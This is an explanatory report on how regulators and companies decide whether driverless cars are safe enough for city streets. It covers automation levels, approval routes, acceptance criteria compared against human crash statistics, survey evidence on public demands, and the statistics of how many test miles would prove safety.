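# How regulators decide when self-driving vehicles are safe enough for city streets

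## What does a regulator decide before driverless cars enter a city?

A driverless car uses hardware and software to drive itself, without any person watching the road. By mid-2024, driverless taxis were operating in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and more than 300 driverless cars were running in Wuhan, China, with the local government's permission, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024). Before a service opens to the public, someone has to decide how much harm the cars may cause and what evidence would show that they stay within that limit. In some countries a public authority decides both in advance, while in others the company largely decides for itself and the authority acts afterwards if the cars prove dangerous.

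### Who watches the road

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task consists of steering, braking, accelerating, and noticing and responding to objects and events, but not choosing the destination. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS because it acts only briefly and leaves the rest of the driving to the driver.

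Nearly every automated driving system (ADS) has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather its maker designed it to drive in. One system might work only at low speed in certain city centers, another only in heavy traffic on certain freeways. Evidence that a system is safe applies to the ODD in which it was tested, so a good record in dry weather in Phoenix is weak evidence that the system would be safe in Boston in the snow.

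SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). Three of them matter most here.

| Level | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system fails or is about to leave its ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Human driver | Human driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, when the system asks |
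| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

At Level 2 the human is still the driver, even with hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the system signals or when something has obviously broken. At Level 4, which includes driverless city taxis, nobody needs to be ready to take over. The system must reach a "minimal risk condition" on its own, for instance by parking at the side of the road, and anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger.

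People may still help a Level 4 car remotely. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The ADS is still driving in this case. If the remote person steers and brakes, that is remote driving, which is not automation.

The automation levels describe which driving tasks are supposed to fall to the person and which to the car. A Level 4 car can still drive badly, so a regulator cannot judge a car's safety from its level.

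### Three legal routes

Under type approval, an authority must certify a vehicle type before anyone can sell or register it. The European Union uses this system, so its lawmakers must write rules for the technology before it can enter the market. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) notes that this approach may cause makers to lose ground to competitors in the United States, and that the authority needs enough expertise to avoid setting infeasible requirements. UN Regulation No. 157, for Level 3 systems, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, for Level 4, both require the maker to prove that its system is "free of unreasonable safety risks". Neither regulation defines risk or safety, but both define "unreasonable" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

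A permit allows a particular company to test or deploy its vehicles on public roads, and the authority can suspend it. Germany issues operating permits for Level 4 vehicles. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits the driving, and the Public Utilities Commission permits the carrying of passengers. Under the rules that Brookings described in 2024, the DMV required the maker to state that it had tested the car and "reasonably determined" that it was safe. In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo run commercial driverless taxis in parts of San Francisco. One commissioner expressed belief in the technology's potential but conceded that the data needed to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist.

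Under federal self-certification in the US, the maker declares that its vehicle meets the rules, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. As of mid-2024, NHTSA had set no national safety standard for automated driving systems (ADSs) and relied on its power over defects, as when Waymo updated its maps and software in June 2024 because its cars were not reliably detecting poles near the roadway. The company therefore judges first whether its vehicle is safe enough. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* describes how Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, promised not to launch between Dallas and Houston until it had completed its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the trucks were safe enough. Aurora reported that the case was 99% complete. The federal and state routes also overlap, since a driverless taxi in San Francisco operates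 under both state permits and federal self-certification.

### What counts as a failure

Anyone who wants to measure safety with a number must first choose which events to count. Deaths are the most serious but the rarest, injury crashes are more common, and crashes of any kind are more common still. Some authorities and companies also count disengagements (when the ADS switches off or a test driver takes over), vehicle immobilizations (when a driverless car stops on the road and needs human help to move), and traffic violations. Crash counts leave out a car that runs a red light without hitting anything, and may also leave out one that gets stuck in front of a fire engine. Some events belong to more than one category. In California in 2021, a software fault shut down a car's driving system and the car rolled into the median strip of a city street, which was both a disengagement and a crash.

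Official American figures for human drivers are reliable for deaths but rougher for everything else. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) provides the counts below, and the rates are those counts divided by the 3.294 trillion miles Americans drove in 2024.

| Event, United States, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million |
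| Injury crashes | 1,676,700 | 51 | 2.0 million |
| Police-reported crashes | 6,180,241 | 188 | 530,000 |

Newer figures exist for deaths only. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. NHTSA's November press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second (it was 1.05 in the first half of 2025), so 1.02 should not be used as a full-year figure. The rate also changes over time. It was 1.38 in 2021, about a quarter higher than in 2025, so a company that still measured its cars against 2021 would face an easier test.

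These rates cover all drivers, including drunk ones, and people disagree about whether that is the right comparison. Even if they agreed, there would be several ways to get the arithmetic wrong.

One mistake is to confuse the number of crashes with the number of vehicles in them. The National Safety Council, an American nonprofit, reports NHTSA's estimates in both units. The 6.18 million police-reported crashes of 2024 involved 10.9 million vehicles, or 188 crashes and 332 vehicles in crashes per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet has 250 crashes per 100 million miles. That is a third higher than the crash rate for human drivers but a quarter lower than their rate of vehicles in crashes. The second comparison is the sound one because the fleet's record counts each of its cars that was in a crash.

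Another mistake in comparing driverless cars with human drivers is to ignore crashes that nobody reports. The National Safety Council puts the 2024 total at 13.1 million crashes with those included, more than double the police count. Companies with automated driving systems have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration since 2021, so comparing every minor crash in a fleet's log with only police-reported human crashes overstates the fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers.

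Whether a regulator counts deaths or all crashes can reverse the verdict on safety, as it does for human drivers. Urban driving is safer when measured by deaths. NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives 2024 death rates of 1.56 per 100 million miles in rural areas and 1.01 in urban ones. But urban driving is about three times as dangerous when measured by all recorded crashes, at least in Texas. The state transportation department's *Statewide Traffic Crash Rates 2025* (2026) reports 47 crashes per 100 million miles on rural interstates and 144 on urban ones, and 101 and 303 on undivided roads with four or more lanes. Texas is one state, but city crashes are generally frequent and mostly slow, which raises the crash rate more than the death rate. An ADS that prevented thousands of minor crashes and no deaths would therefore look excellent if the regulator counted all crashes,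 but no better than a human if it counted only deaths.

### Miles or hours

Exposure, the amount of driving over which someone counts the failures, can be in miles or in hours. American road statistics use miles. Some safety rules use hours of operation. To convert, multiply the rate per mile by the average speed:

deaths per hour = deaths per mile × miles per hour

The urban rate of 1.01 deaths per 100 million miles is 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, including stops at traffic lights, that is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or one death in 5 million hours of driving. At 30 miles per hour, it would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 3.3 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drove 20 hours a day would log 7.3 million hours a year. At the human urban rate and an average of 20 miles per hour, that would mean about 1.5 deaths a year.

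Counting deaths by the hour makes slow cars look safer than they are. If an ADS drives at 10 miles per hour where people drive at 20, and has the same death rate per mile, its death rate per hour is half theirs, even though each trip is just as dangerous. Counting by the mile misses the time a car spends stationary, such as twenty minutes stuck in a junction.

### The criterion, the target and the metric

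People arguing about thresholds often confuse three things. The metric is the quantity being measured, such as deaths per hour. The acceptance criterion is the level of that quantity, or of risk more broadly, that an authority or company judges tolerable. The validation target is the test result that the authority or company will accept as showing that the cars meet the criterion.

Suppose a regulator takes the human figure just worked out and rules that city taxis may cause no more than 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. This limit is an acceptance criterion, a judgment about how much risk people should have to accept, and no experiment can supply it. A modest test program is too small to measure such a low rate, so the regulator also needs a target based on a more common event, such as injury crashes. American roads had about 43 injury crashes for each death in 2024. If the same ratio held for the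 ADS, the criterion would correspond to one injury crash in roughly 116,000 hours, which is a rate one could test for. But the ratio might not hold. A system that rarely bumps into other cars but misses pedestrians in the dark would have fewer injury crashes for each death, so it could meet the target and still exceed the limit on deaths.

Axios describes the standard for self-driving vehicles as "better than a human driver", which is an acceptance criterion that doesn't specify a metric or a target. A required test mileage, such as California's 50,000 miles, is a validation target and leaves open how many deaths would be tolerable.

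The word "safe" makes this worse because it has more than one meaning. Engineers call a car safe if it poses no unacceptable risk, judged by how likely harm is and how severe it would be, so a safe car may still kill someone. Nolte and colleagues found that dictionaries and some legal writing lean towards an absolute sense, in which safe means out of harm's way. A company and a city council can therefore agree that the cars must be safe but mean different things.

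### Why city streets are a different problem

City streets have oncoming traffic, people crossing on foot and junctions with traffic lights, all of which motorways are designed to exclude. American statistics separate only urban from rural roads, and they count urban freeways as urban, but the contrast is still large. By the counts in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), pedestrians and cyclists made up 29% of deaths on urban roads in 2024 and 8% of those on rural roads. Intersections accounted for 34% of urban deaths and 17% of rural deaths.

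Lower speeds protect people less than one might expect, partly because pedestrians have no seat belt or crumple zone. Almost 7,000 people died in 2024 on urban roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, 31% of all urban road deaths.

Emergency scenes are harder still, because police officers and firefighters override the ordinary rules of the road with gestures, cones and parked vehicles. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 car in a freeway traffic jam reaches a crash where responders are sending everyone to the exit, and the human takes over when the system prompts them to. A Level 4 taxi has no driver on board to take over. Officials in San Francisco and Los Angeles raised first-responder problems when they opposed the 2023 expansion of driverless taxis, but the state commission approved it.

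A driverless car that can't interpret a situation on a city street can stop, which takes little room at 20 miles per hour. But the stopped car may block a bus, an ambulance or a whole junction. Nolte and colleagues treat this trade-off as unavoidable in any design, because a car cautious enough to avoid every risk would no longer provide much mobility. A regulator who counts only crashes will favor the car that stops whenever a situation is unclear, and will miss the delays to people stuck behind it.

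## How safe is safe enough, and compared with whom?

Most proposed acceptance criteria require an automated driving system (ADS) to beat the death rate of human driving by some factor. Proposed factors range from barely more than one to a thousand, and their supporters also disagree about which human drivers to measure.

### Which human driver?

The simplest rule is that an ADS must be at least as safe as the average human driver. This gives regulators a ready benchmark, since American urban roads had 1.01 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. But the average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone, so an ADS could match it and still drive worse than most people do most of the time. It also includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, and a new taxi should be safer than those even with a human driver. Marco Conner of Families for Safe Streets, an American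 group founded by people whose relatives were killed or badly hurt in crashes, thinks the rule is far too weak. Writing in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), Conner likened it to asking whether a new seat belt works as well as no seat belt.

A stricter rule compares the ADS with a sober, attentive driver. This is closer to the legal standard for human drivers, who can't excuse a crash by pointing out that other people drive drunk. But nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Police can test for alcohol, but they often can't establish that someone was tired or distracted, and nobody counts the miles people drive in that state. Rules that use this benchmark therefore have to rely on models of how a careful driver would react in particular situations.

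### Principles borrowed from engineering

Carmakers also work with more general principles. The international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) says the standard offers four principles as a basis for an acceptance criterion and permits others.

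Positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives appointed by the transport minister, adopted this as an ethical rule. In its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the commission wrote that licensing an automated driving system is not justifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission accepted that some crashes would remain unavoidable, and did not regard them as grounds for refusing a license if the balance was positive. It specified neither a metric nor a margin, so on a literal reading, a reduction of one death would be enough. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment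 of Automated Driving Systems*, give a stricter version that compares the system with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human, so being safer than older cars is not enough.

GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares a new system with the existing one. If the existing system is human traffic, this comes close to the average-driver rule. The first company to run driverless taxis has no comparable system to match, but a regulator could then hold the next company to the first one's safety record, and the standard would rise with each improvement.

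Minimum endogenous mortality uses the lowest death rate of any age group in developed countries, that of children between about 5 and 15, as its baseline instead of human driving. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts this rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and allows a single technical system to add up to a twentieth of it, or one death a year for every 100,000 people.

ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) requires the maker to keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost too much for the safety it would add. A car much safer than any human driver still fails if a cheap extra sensor would have saved more lives. ALARP sets no numerical threshold, and the maker usually knows far more than the regulator about what an improvement would cost.

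"Absence of unreasonable risk", the phrase in UN and EU rules, is even broader and could cover any of the others. EU law ties it to a competently and carefully driven vehicle, but Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that someone still has to quantify that description.

Where a principle does rest on human crash statistics, the arithmetic is short. An example in ISO 21448 concerns automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking for nothing. The acceptable rate of false braking comes from the average distance that people drive between rear-end collisions:

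distance between collisions = total distance driven ÷ number of collisions

To be cautious, the engineer takes the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, and may then multiply the result by a safety factor greater than one. The same method works for deaths. In 2024, Americans drove 84 million miles per death, so a safety factor of ten would require an ADS to average 840 million miles per death.

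### One fleet, different verdicts

Suppose that driverless taxis drive a billion miles a year in an American city of 2 million people. At the national urban rate, human drivers would cause about ten deaths over that distance, about three of them among pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose also that the taxis cause eight deaths, three inside vehicles and five among pedestrians and cyclists, and that sober, attentive drivers would cause six. All these figures are long-run averages.

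| Principle | Most deaths allowed per year | Does the fleet pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 10 | Yes |
| Positive risk balance, against average traffic | Fewer than 10 | Yes |
| Sober, attentive driver | 6 | No |
| GAMAB, if a rival ADS would cause 5 | 5 | No |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 20 | Yes |
| Ten times safer than average | 1 | No |
| ALARP | No fixed number | Only if no affordable improvement remains |

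The fleet has a positive risk balance because it prevents four deaths among people in vehicles and adds two among people outside them. The net total doesn't determine whether that exchange is acceptable.

Under minimum endogenous mortality, the fleet could kill twice as many people as human drivers would and still pass, because the limit depends on the city's population and not on the distance driven. The same limit becomes strict if the fleet grows. For the whole United States, with about 340 million people, it would allow 3,400 road deaths a year, less than a tenth of the 2024 total. The rule might work as a cap on a whole industry, but it would be a poor test of whether a particular car drives well, because its strictness depends on the size of the fleet.

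### The case for starting early

The best-known argument for a low threshold comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The report compares letting consumers have automated cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Its model calculates deaths in each year with and without automation, using assumptions about how quickly people switch to automated cars, how quickly those cars improve, how much more people drive and how much safer ordinary cars become.

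RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, so they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario the researchers tried, and over the short term in most.

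These are comparisons of policies, not forecasts (nobody could buy such a car in 2020), and they depend heavily on what happens after the launch. If automated cars drove 1% of American miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 40 lives a year. Nearly all of the 1.1 million lives saved would come later, from cars that have become much safer and much more common. The argument therefore works only if early deployment speeds up improvement. Kalra and Groves thought it would, because machine learning improves with experience on varied roads. They found rapid improvement without widespread deployment implausible.

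Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt that. Streetsblog USA reports that the company claims to be roughly eight to twelve times safer than human drivers, though Conner calls the data limited and says it needs independent checking. A car that is 90% safer, which RAND called nearly perfect, has a tenth of the crashes, so it is ten times safer. If Waymo's claim is right, the company has roughly reached that threshold with a taxi fleet that does a tiny share of the country's driving. But the fleet gained part of its experience by carrying the public, which is the mechanism Kalra and Groves had in mind, only on a smaller scale.

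The length of the delay also matters. The two scenarios differ by 520,000 lives and 20 years, an average of 26,000 lives for each year of delay. That is a strong argument against a strict threshold if it would really delay a national changeover for decades, but a much weaker one against asking a taxi company for another year of evidence before it enters a new city.

More driving could also reduce the safety gains. The psychologist Bonnefon, in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, imagines human drivers who cover a billion miles a year and kill seven people, and automated cars that would kill five over the same distance. If people find the cars so pleasant that they travel twice as far, deaths rise to ten. RAND's model allows for changes in travel, so this example challenges the inputs more than the method. But it shows that an ADS can meet any limit on deaths per mile while total deaths rise.

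Kalra said the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

In a 2026 statement, *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, called for "progress, not perfection" and warned against keeping safer vehicles off the road in pursuit of a perfect record. The transport writer Zipper (2026) counters in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that even if the cars prove less dangerous, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. If he is right, a city could delay driverless taxis without losing the lives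 they might have saved, provided it uses those other methods.

### What the public asks for

Surveys suggest that most people want a much larger margin than 10%. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, questioned 499 people in China. Some rated risks from human-driven vehicles, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and the others rated the same risks from self-driving vehicles. The researchers then worked out how rare each kind of risk had to be for the same share of people to accept it. Respondents implicitly wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

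Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 and 2.4, respectively, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries. Interviewers had recruited people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, so the samples were not nationally representative.

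The ratios are more believable than the absolute levels of risk people said they would accept. Half of the Korean respondents would accept 2.2 deaths per million people a year from self-driving vehicles, when the country's actual road death rate was 38 times that. But they would accept only 10 per million from human drivers, about an eighth of the actual rate. Taken literally, their answers mean that they considered existing traffic too dangerous to accept. The gap was wider in China, where the actual death rate was about 90 times what half the respondents would accept from human drivers. A legislature could reasonably use the factor of four or five, but hardly the absolute figures.

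Americans were also demanding, according to *How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021). In the first survey, with 1,745 usable responses from a representative panel, only 11% of those asked about a self-driving car said they would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that people think they drive much better than average. The median respondent believed 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the higher people rated their own driving, the safer they wanted the car to be.

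A second survey asked 896 people about rank instead of accident rates, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. A follow-up experiment with 1,925 people first told half of them that people commonly overrate their own driving. Those participants rated themselves at the 61st percentile on average instead of the 73rd, and they demanded less of human taxi drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed. Overconfidence therefore explains only part of what people demand of self-driving cars, and they also seem to distrust the machine itself. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

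All these answers concerned hypothetical cars, and the researchers warned that real behavior could differ. Most respondents had never had the chance to take a driverless taxi, and people who have ridden in one may ask for less safety. But public acceptance depends on more than willingness to ride, since pedestrians are exposed to the cars without having chosen them. Shariff and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. A car sold on its safety could provoke the same reaction when it kills someone, which makes Kalra's worry about a backlash more plausible.

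### A thousand times safer

Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driving automation, proposed the most demanding of these numbers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated that human driving causes one death per million hours and argued that society would accept machines only at one per billion hours (10⁻⁹). They based the lower figure on the rate at which airbags kill people and on aviation standards, where 10⁻⁹ is the chance that a wing will come off in mid-air.

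The figure for human driving was rounded. At 30 miles per hour, the American rate in 2024 was about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so the proposed target is closer to 360 times safer than human driving. That is still very strict. Applied to all American driving, it would allow about 110 deaths a year instead of 39,254. It would allow the billion-mile taxi fleet in the example, averaging 20 miles per hour, one death every 20 years.

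The paper argues by analogy with airbags and aircraft, and offers no survey or cost estimate to show that people would refuse a car 50 times safer than a human driver. The two rates also count different things. The human rate includes deaths whoever was to blame, while the paper aims for cars that never cause a crash and concedes that other drivers might still hit them. It uses the target mainly to argue that road mileage could never prove a car safe, since by its estimate the proof would take about 30 billion miles and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. It proposes instead to write down mathematical rules of careful driving and verify that the car obeys them. The 10⁻⁹ target is clear enough to serve as a legal limit on deaths, but no regulator could check directly, before deployment, that a car meets it.

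### Who bears the risk

Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that the cars be about ten times safer than the average human driver before approval, because tests and simulations leave out strange situations that nobody thought of. If a safety estimate turned out to be wrong by a factor of five, a car that seemed ten times safer than a human driver would still be twice as safe, while a car that seemed 10% safer would be far less safe than a human driver.

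A safety margin does not determine how the remaining harm is distributed, and Koopman does not treat a good average as sufficient. His talk *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists ethics, managing uncertainty and supporting the vehicle over its lifetime as separate aspects of safety. For him, the most important ethical issue is who decides that a car is safe enough, and based on what data. A company that picks its own metric can pick one that leaves out the people its cars endanger.

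Risk can move between groups without anyone intending it. In Bonnefon's example, a car that leaves a cyclist a little less room when overtaking makes the cyclist slightly less safe and its own passengers slightly safer. One human driver could do this for a lifetime without hurting anybody, but tens of thousands of cars running the same software would change the accident statistics. Regulators have acted on small transfers of risk before. A 1996 British study estimated that bull bars, the metal guards on the front of some cars, killed two or three more pedestrians a year in the United Kingdom, and the European Union eventually banned them. Software is harder to regulate because the transfer comes from many small decisions rather than one visible part.

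Under the German commission's rules, those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The commission thought that programming a car to minimize casualties could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people nobody can yet identify. The commission was discussing unavoidable crashes, but if a regulator applied the same condition to licensing, the taxi fleet in the example would fail because pedestrians and cyclists would be worse off than before. Bonnefon doubts that today's distribution of deaths deserves such protection, because it came about through drivers' reflexes and road layouts and nobody chose it as fair.

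### Turning a principle into law

A legal threshold must lead two officials with the same records to the same verdict. The average-driver rule can do this if the law specifies the metric, the place and the year. Positive risk balance needs those details plus a minimum margin. GAMAB would also require companies to publish comparable records, and would make one company's permission to operate depend on a rival's success. The attentive-driver rule works better as a test of behavior in defined situations than as a crash rate. ALARP and absence of unreasonable risk can be legal duties, but an official must then judge each manufacturer's reasoning case by case.

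*Safety First, Always*, from Families for Safe Streets with contributions from Koopman, contains the proposal here that reads most like a statute. Before full commercial deployment, an ADS's rates of deaths, injuries and crashes would have to average no more than a tenth of the human rates, weighted by how much it drives in each authorized ODD. It would also have to be no worse than human drivers in any single ODD.

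The second condition matters when an ADS is safer than human drivers on average but not in every ODD. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles both by day and by night, and the authority treats day and night as separate ODDs. An ADS has 3 by day, when it does 95% of its driving, and 130 by night. Its average is 9.35, less than a tenth of the human rate, but its rate at night is 30% higher than theirs, so the rule would keep it off the road at night.

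The result depends on how the authority divides driving conditions into ODDs. If it approved day and night as a single ODD, the same car would pass. Narrower ODDs leave fewer miles, and so less evidence, for each one. The rule also sets a standard for each place and condition but not for each group of people, so a car could still shift some risk from passengers to pedestrians within one ODD. A legislature could fix this by requiring separate rates for people outside the vehicle, but that would take even more data.

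The group would have regulators approve each of five stages, from simulation to full deployment, so that limited operation could supply some of the evidence. Regulators would not have to choose, as in RAND's two scenarios, between allowing sales to everyone and keeping the cars off the market for 20 years. But the final stage would still require a tenfold improvement in safety, which Kalra and Groves considered near perfection. Whether that requirement would lead to more deaths depends on how much driving the earlier stages allow.

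## How many miles of driving would prove a car safe?

Suppose a company's driverless cars cover 10 million miles without killing anyone. Human drivers in the United States average 84 million miles per death, so an equally dangerous fleet would have an 89% chance of the same clean record. A clean record is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe fleet would be unlikely to match it, and because deaths are rare, that takes a great deal of driving.

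### The zero-failure formula

Let r be the chance of a failure in any one mile, where a failure is whatever event the regulator has chosen to count. The chance of getting through one mile without a failure is 1 − r. If a failure in one mile makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting through two miles is (1 − r) × (1 − r), and the chance of getting through n miles is 1 − r multiplied by itself n times. When r is very small, this is almost exactly

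chance of no failures = e^(−rn)

where e is about 2.718 and rn is the average number of failures to expect over that distance. A fleet that drives far enough to expect one failure has a 37% chance of having none. At two expected failures the chance is 14%, and at three it is 5%.

Statisticians often accept a 5% risk of being fooled, which they call 95% confidence. Three expected failures bring the risk down to that level, so the rule is

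failure-free miles needed = 3 ÷ r

To show that a car kills less often than once in 84 million miles, its maker needs about 252 million miles without a death. The table applies the rule to the American rates for 2024.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it, 95% confidence | Same, 99% confidence | To show a tenth of the human rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
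| Deaths | 1.19 | 252 million | 387 million | 2.5 billion |
| Injury crashes | 51 | 5.9 million | 9.0 million | 59 million |
| Police-reported crashes | 188 | 1.6 million | 2.5 million | 16 million |
| All crashes, including unreported ones | 398 | 750,000 | 1.2 million | 7.5 million |

These figures depend on the benchmark. Using the urban death rate of 1.01 raises the first figure to 297 million miles. Counting vehicles in police-reported crashes, which is the fairer comparison for a fleet, lowers the 1.6 million figure to 900,000.

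"95% confidence" means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safe. If twenty such designs each drove 252 million miles, one of them on average would finish without a death and pass.

The formula also assumes that r stays the same throughout the test and that failures are independent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings can break these assumptions, though it describes the results as a useful approximation. Independence is a particular worry for a fleet because all its cars run the same software. A thousand trips through one junction therefore reveal less than a thousand trips through different junctions.

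### RAND's three questions

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, contains the best-known version of this calculation. Google's fleet then had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving 24 hours a day all year at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. They used the human rates for 2013 as benchmarks.

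| How many miles would it take... | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| without a failure, to show that the rate is no higher than the human one? | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| to measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20%? | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
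| to show that the rate is 20% better than the human one? | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

These figures all assume 95% confidence. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% when they test components. That would cut the requirement from 275 million miles to about 64 million, but a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would then have a 50% chance of passing.

Measuring a self-driving car's death rate takes so many miles because it requires counting deaths. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so measuring a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths. At one death per 92 million miles, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and kill about that many people before anyone could measure their death rate this precisely.

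The third question involves two possible mistakes: passing a car that is no better than a human driver, and failing one that is better. Confidence limits the risk of the first mistake, and power is the chance of avoiding the second. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 99. The gap of 25 is two and a half times the random variation, enough for 95% confidence and 80% power. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles, but a test of that length has only 50% power, so a car that was 20% safer would be as likely to fail as to pass. For a car only 5% safer, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the imagined fleet nearly 10,000 years to drive.

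"Driving to Safety" concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars, and called for other kinds of tests, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the paper, was married to an engineer on Google's driverless car project at the time, and the conclusion suits companies that want to release cars before they are proven safe. The paper states that neither he nor Google influenced it, and anyone can check its calculations.

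### What has changed since 2016

The formulas still hold, but the hypothetical fleet is out of date. A thousand taxis driving 20 hours a day at 20 miles per hour cover 146 million miles a year, so they could reach 252 million in less than two years. Driverless fleets have now driven hundreds of millions of miles.

Whether that is enough depends on how much safer the cars are. A car with a tenth of the human death rate would have a 74% chance of covering 252 million miles without a death. Showing that a 20% safer car is better than a human driver would take 11 billion miles, or 78 years of driving by the thousand taxis. Large improvements are much easier to prove than small ones. A regulator who demands a tenth of the human death rate may learn fairly quickly that a very good car is better than a human driver, but will wait about ten times as long for proof that it meets the limit.

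In 2016, Automotive Fleet's *new testing methods urged for self driving cars* quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That is still true of deaths, but it was too pessimistic about injury crashes if the cars are much safer than human drivers. At the 2024 rate, human drivers would have about five injury crashes in 10 million miles. A car ten times safer would have a 91% chance of having no more than one, and a count that low would show with 95% confidence that the car is safer than human drivers.

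The conclusion about proof before release has held up better. Companies drove those hundreds of millions of miles after regulators had let their cars onto the streets without a driver. A company applying for its first permit today has no such record, and a pilot fleet of 100 cars would still need more than a decade to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

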